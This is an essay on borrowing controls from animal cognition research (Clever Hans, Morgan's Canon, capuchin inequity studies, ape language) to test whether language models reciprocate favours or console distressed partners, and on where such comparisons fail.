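Tests designed for one kind of subject can mislead researchers who use them on another. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give an example from research on whether dogs track hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they couldn't track it. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs do track hidden objects.

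Language models have a similar problem with large numbers. They process common numbers such as 100 and 99 as single units, whereas a person reads a sum like 100100100 + 999999 digit by digit. Accuracy improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem. A model that divides a large, awkward number of credits unevenly may therefore have made an arithmetic error, so the researcher should use small sums or provide a calculator.

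Voudouris and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, crediting a system with an ability it lacks. Image-recognition systems can identify objects about as accurately as people, yet fail on altered images that look the same to us, because they rely mostly on surface features such as texture. Clever Hans, the horse, similarly gave the right answers by reading his questioners' faces. Pfungst controlled for this by using a questioner who didn't know the answer. A researcher could adapt this control by having the scenarios written by someone who knows which facts to include but not which version is expected to make the model generous.

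Research on ape language went wrong partly because it lacked such controls. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs within a few years and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how researchers collected impressive anecdotes like this without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. One 16-sign "sentence" by another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, consisted of repeated requests for an orange. The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

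A transcript in which one model tells another that criticism "says nothing about your value" is much the same kind of evidence as "water bird". The transcript shows that the model can produce such a sentence, but not that it does so more often with distressed partners than with others.

### Morgan's Canon

Animal psychologists have long had a rule against generous interpretations of behavior. In the late nineteenth century, George Romanes studied animals by imagining what he would do in their situation, a method he called "introspection by analogy". *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* recounts that Conwy Lloyd Morgan responded with a stricter principle. Morgan's Canon, published in 1894, forbids explaining an animal's behavior as "the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" when "one which stands lower in the psychological scale" could account for it.

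Morgan's own dog shows why he wanted such a rule. The dog accidentally lifted the latch of a garden gate with its head, and learned to open the gate by repeating the movement. Someone who saw only the learned behavior could wrongly conclude that the dog understood latches.

The best argument for applying the Canon to language models is that we already know they can imitate text. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that the Canon works best where researchers have independent evidence of the simpler ability. For instance, nearly all vertebrates can learn associations, so it makes sense to rule out association before crediting a vertebrate with anything more sophisticated. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its human authors did, so it seems equally reasonable to rule out imitation before crediting the model with a social disposition.

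Morgan's canon favours the explanation that requires the lower mental ability, but it is hard to decide which ability is lower in a language model. When a capuchin refuses cucumber after seeing its neighbour get a grape, disappointment is the lower explanation because the monkey only has to compare two foods. To object to unfairness, it must also compare itself with its neighbour. For a language model, the order may well be reversed. "Equal pay for equal work" is a common phrase in human writing, so a model could easily learn to object to unequal pay. Disappointment, if it means having an unmet expectation, may be harder for a model to acquire. Morgan assumed that higher abilities evolved from lower ones, but a language model's abilities did not develop in that order.

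If a model repays favours in 40 unfamiliar settings, a single tendency to reciprocate may be a simpler explanation than imitation of 40 remembered examples. Tomasello and Call made a similar argument in the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know or have merely learned rules about behaviour. They argued that understanding could explain all the results at once, while the alternative needed a new rule for each experiment.

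*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that critics confuse levels of explanation when they say a model is only predicting the next word, even if that sounds simpler than other explanations. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular man shared his lunch out of gratitude or embarrassment. Similarly, pretraining rewards next-word prediction, but this doesn't tell us what the model learned in order to do it.

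Many philosophers now consider Morgan's Canon a hindrance. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss add that sceptics need a reason for treating their own hypothesis as the default. The Canon is still useful as a reminder to test explanations we already have grounds to take seriously, such as imitation and trained norms. But when two explanations fit the data equally well, the Canon is a poor way to choose between them, and the researcher needs another experiment.

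### A monkey has not read the study

Unlike a capuchin, a language model may have learned about the 2003 study in which capuchins refused cucumber, whether from the original paper, its critics or the newspaper coverage. When a model behaves as a theory predicts, this is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the same behaviour in an animal. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) calls extrapolation from training text the most critical alternative explanation of a model's behaviour. Using a new story may prevent the model from recalling a known result, but it can still work out what people would probably do in that story.

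The paper proposes having at least two other language models forecast the result, including, where possible, one trained before the study appeared. Suppose they predict that the subject model will share credits in 70 percent of runs after a gift and 30 percent after a refusal. If the subject's behavior matches the forecast, it could be extrapolating from text. If it instead shares in 70 percent of runs after a gift and 65 percent after a refusal, extrapolation is a less likely explanation, and the researcher might look at post-training.

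This only partly solves the problem, because a successful forecast doesn't show that the subject model was extrapolating. Forecasters should also be able to predict a model with a stable disposition to reciprocate, just as we can predict that a considerate friend will return a favour.

### Evolutionary history

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six to eight million years ago. If both console victims of aggression, they may have inherited the tendency and some of the mechanism behind it. In *Social interdependencies*, Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart trace such behaviour back further, to parental care. They propose that the motives and hormones that make parents look after their young later came to support bonds with other relatives, mates and unrelated companions. On this account, similar behaviour in two related species is some evidence of a similar cause. The inference fails for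 a language model because the model shares no ancestor with us.

Distantly related species can also develop similar abilities independently. Scrub jays and cuttlefish, whose lineages separated over 550 million years ago, both seem to remember what they ate, where and when. Both also live with an unpredictable food supply, which may explain the similarity. Language models can't provide independent cases because they learned from the writing of humans, who already reciprocate. Finding that 20 models returned favours would not show that reciprocity tends to develop in any intelligent agent.

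A test scenario cannot give a language model an evolutionary past. Researchers interested in the independent origins of these behaviors could study agents that learn without human text. Yoshida and Man trained such agents to share food, but the agents were designed so that a partner's hunger counted partly as their own. Training history helps explain a language model's behavior, much as evolutionary history helps explain an animal's. Developers can record that training and repeat it with some material removed, whereas researchers cannot rerun the evolution of capuchins.

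### Needs that food meets

In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of different strengths and noted when they abandoned their shells. A crab needs its shell for protection, so leaving it is a sacrifice. A monkey that refuses cucumber also gives up food. Credits don't feed or protect a language model, so a gift of credits doesn't show that the model gave up anything it valued.

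A researcher can partly fix this by making the credits necessary for a task, then imitate hunger by varying how many the task requires. A subject model with 40 credits, for example, might have 20, 35 or 60 searches left to run. If it gives away fewer credits when it needs more of them, the credits evidently have some influence on its choices.

That still doesn't show that the model feels a loss. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) discusses a "same effect, same cause" principle that some philosophers apply to animals. If feelings explain a behaviour in humans, they are also the best explanation of that behaviour in an animal, other things being equal. Other things aren't equal for a language model, because it has learned from many descriptions of people avoiding pain and regretting losses. Its choices alone therefore can't support the same inference,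 however much the task depends on them.

### One continuing individual

When a chimpanzee shares leaves in the afternoon with a companion that groomed it that morning, the same animal has received the favour and returned it. A language model may receive a favour in one session and return it in another that shares only the weights and a written record with the first. Many other sessions with the same weights may be running at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the impression of a single lasting partner the "persistent interlocutor illusion", and *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* argues that the illusion will persist.

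We can't infer a language model's lasting attitude towards a partner from one session. Its long-run self-interest is also harder to define, because a later session would receive any repayment.

Researchers can test whether reciprocity depends on stored records by giving agents memory files that last between sessions, then swapping the files. Suppose agent A's file records that agent C once repaired its search tool, while agent B's file records no such favour. If B helps C after the swap and A no longer does, the reciprocity depends on the file. A claim about reciprocity would then apply to a model together with its file, rather than to the model alone.

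The lack of a single continuing subject also has an advantage, since a researcher can start two runs of a model from exactly the same point, while a monkey's first meeting with a partner can't be repeated.

### The physiology of distress

Researchers can measure distress in mammals without relying on cries or facial expressions. Van Schaik and colleagues cite evidence that separating parents from their young raises the stress hormone cortisol in both. They also cite studies in which animals' oxytocin rose specifically when they groomed a bonded partner. Humans have the same hormones and can report how they feel, which links the measurements to feelings at least indirectly.

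Without that link, we can't conclude that an agent is distressed just because its messages sound distressed, or that another model comforts it out of shared distress. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude can only partly replace the link, because nobody has connected them to anything a model feels.

In the vole experiment, blocking oxytocin receptors stopped the extra grooming. A researcher can run a similar test on a language model by suppressing its representation of its partner's distress and checking whether the comforting stops. This can support a claim about the mechanism behind the comforting, but not a claim about whether the model feels anything.

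### Two anthropocentric errors

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human, usually without good reason. People are prone to it with language models because they are used to assuming that fluent replies come from a mind. *LLMorphism* (2026) notes that for most of history, almost all open-ended, meaningful language came from people. Anthropocentrism means treating humans as special or as the standard for everything else, which can lead researchers to overlook abilities in other species. De Waal called the refusal to recognise such abilities "anthropodenial".

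Millière and Rathkopf describe two anthropocentric errors in research on language models. The first, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Suppose a subject model is given a log of transfers from four partners and must immediately name one to receive its spare credits. It chooses almost at random, and the researcher reports that it doesn't reciprocate. If the same model consistently chooses the most generous partner when it can add up the transfers before answering, the report was wrong.

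Another possible cause is interference from something else the model has learned. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made mistakes, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered. In a social test, a trained habit of splitting everything evenly could similarly hide an ability to tell generous partners from stingy ones.

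The other error is mechanistic chauvinism, which means refusing to count an ability as real because it works differently in humans. Consolation is defined as friendly contact with someone in distress, so it doesn't require the consoler to share that distress. A nurse can comfort a frightened patient without becoming frightened. Stress hormones in prairie voles rose to match those of the companions they groomed, but a model wouldn't need a matching state to console its partner. If the researcher claimed that the model had empathy, it would be fair to ask about the mechanism, because that claim is about what produces the comfort.

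A sceptic can reply that human-like output from a system trained on human text deserves extra suspicion. An article on YFile (2023), York University's news site, describes a "gaming problem", in which systems without feelings can use human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that persuades people they have feelings, even if nobody intends to deceive them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts such systems with a mouse. A researcher who sees signs of feeling in a mouse doesn't have to worry that it has learned what people find persuasive.

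Millière and Rathkopf consider a related objection, that human cognition is the only suitable standard for systems that learned from human data. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that a model shouldn't have to match them in every respect to qualify. Their reply works better against this objection than against the gaming problem, which concerns how much a human-like result proves.

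The suspicion seems justified, but its strength should depend on the test and the claim. It should be strongest where human writing gives the most guidance, as when a user reports a bereavement. It should be weaker where the familiar response would be wrong, as when a button marked "cooperate" deletes the subject model's work. The gaming problem also damages claims about feelings much more than claims about reciprocity. A model that learned from human text to treat partners according to their conduct, and does so across new settings, reciprocates in the functional sense. Having learned this from human text matters to the claim that nobody taught it a rule, but not to whether its behaviour depends on what its partners did.

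### Which comparisons hold

The controls are logically sound for both animals and models because they assume nothing about the subject's biology. Showing a higher reward that nobody receives helps separate disappointment from inequity aversion in a capuchin, a child or a language model. Comparing responses to a distressed partner and a calm one is equally informative for all three.

Comparing the results is riskier. The claim that a model objects to unequal rewards "like capuchins" relies on disputed evidence about capuchins, and the model may have learned about that evidence in training. A model and an animal can also behave alike for different reasons, so the similarity doesn't support a shared origin. It supports shared feelings even less, because the usual argument from animal behaviour to animal feelings depends on there being no obvious alternative explanation, and a language model's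 behaviour could be explained by its training on human text.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some psychological terms imply that their subject may be a moral agent or may deserve moral consideration. "Consolation", for example, suggests that one party cares and the other suffers. A researcher can avoid that suggestion by reporting that the model sent friendly messages to distressed partners 32 percentage points more often than to calm ones.
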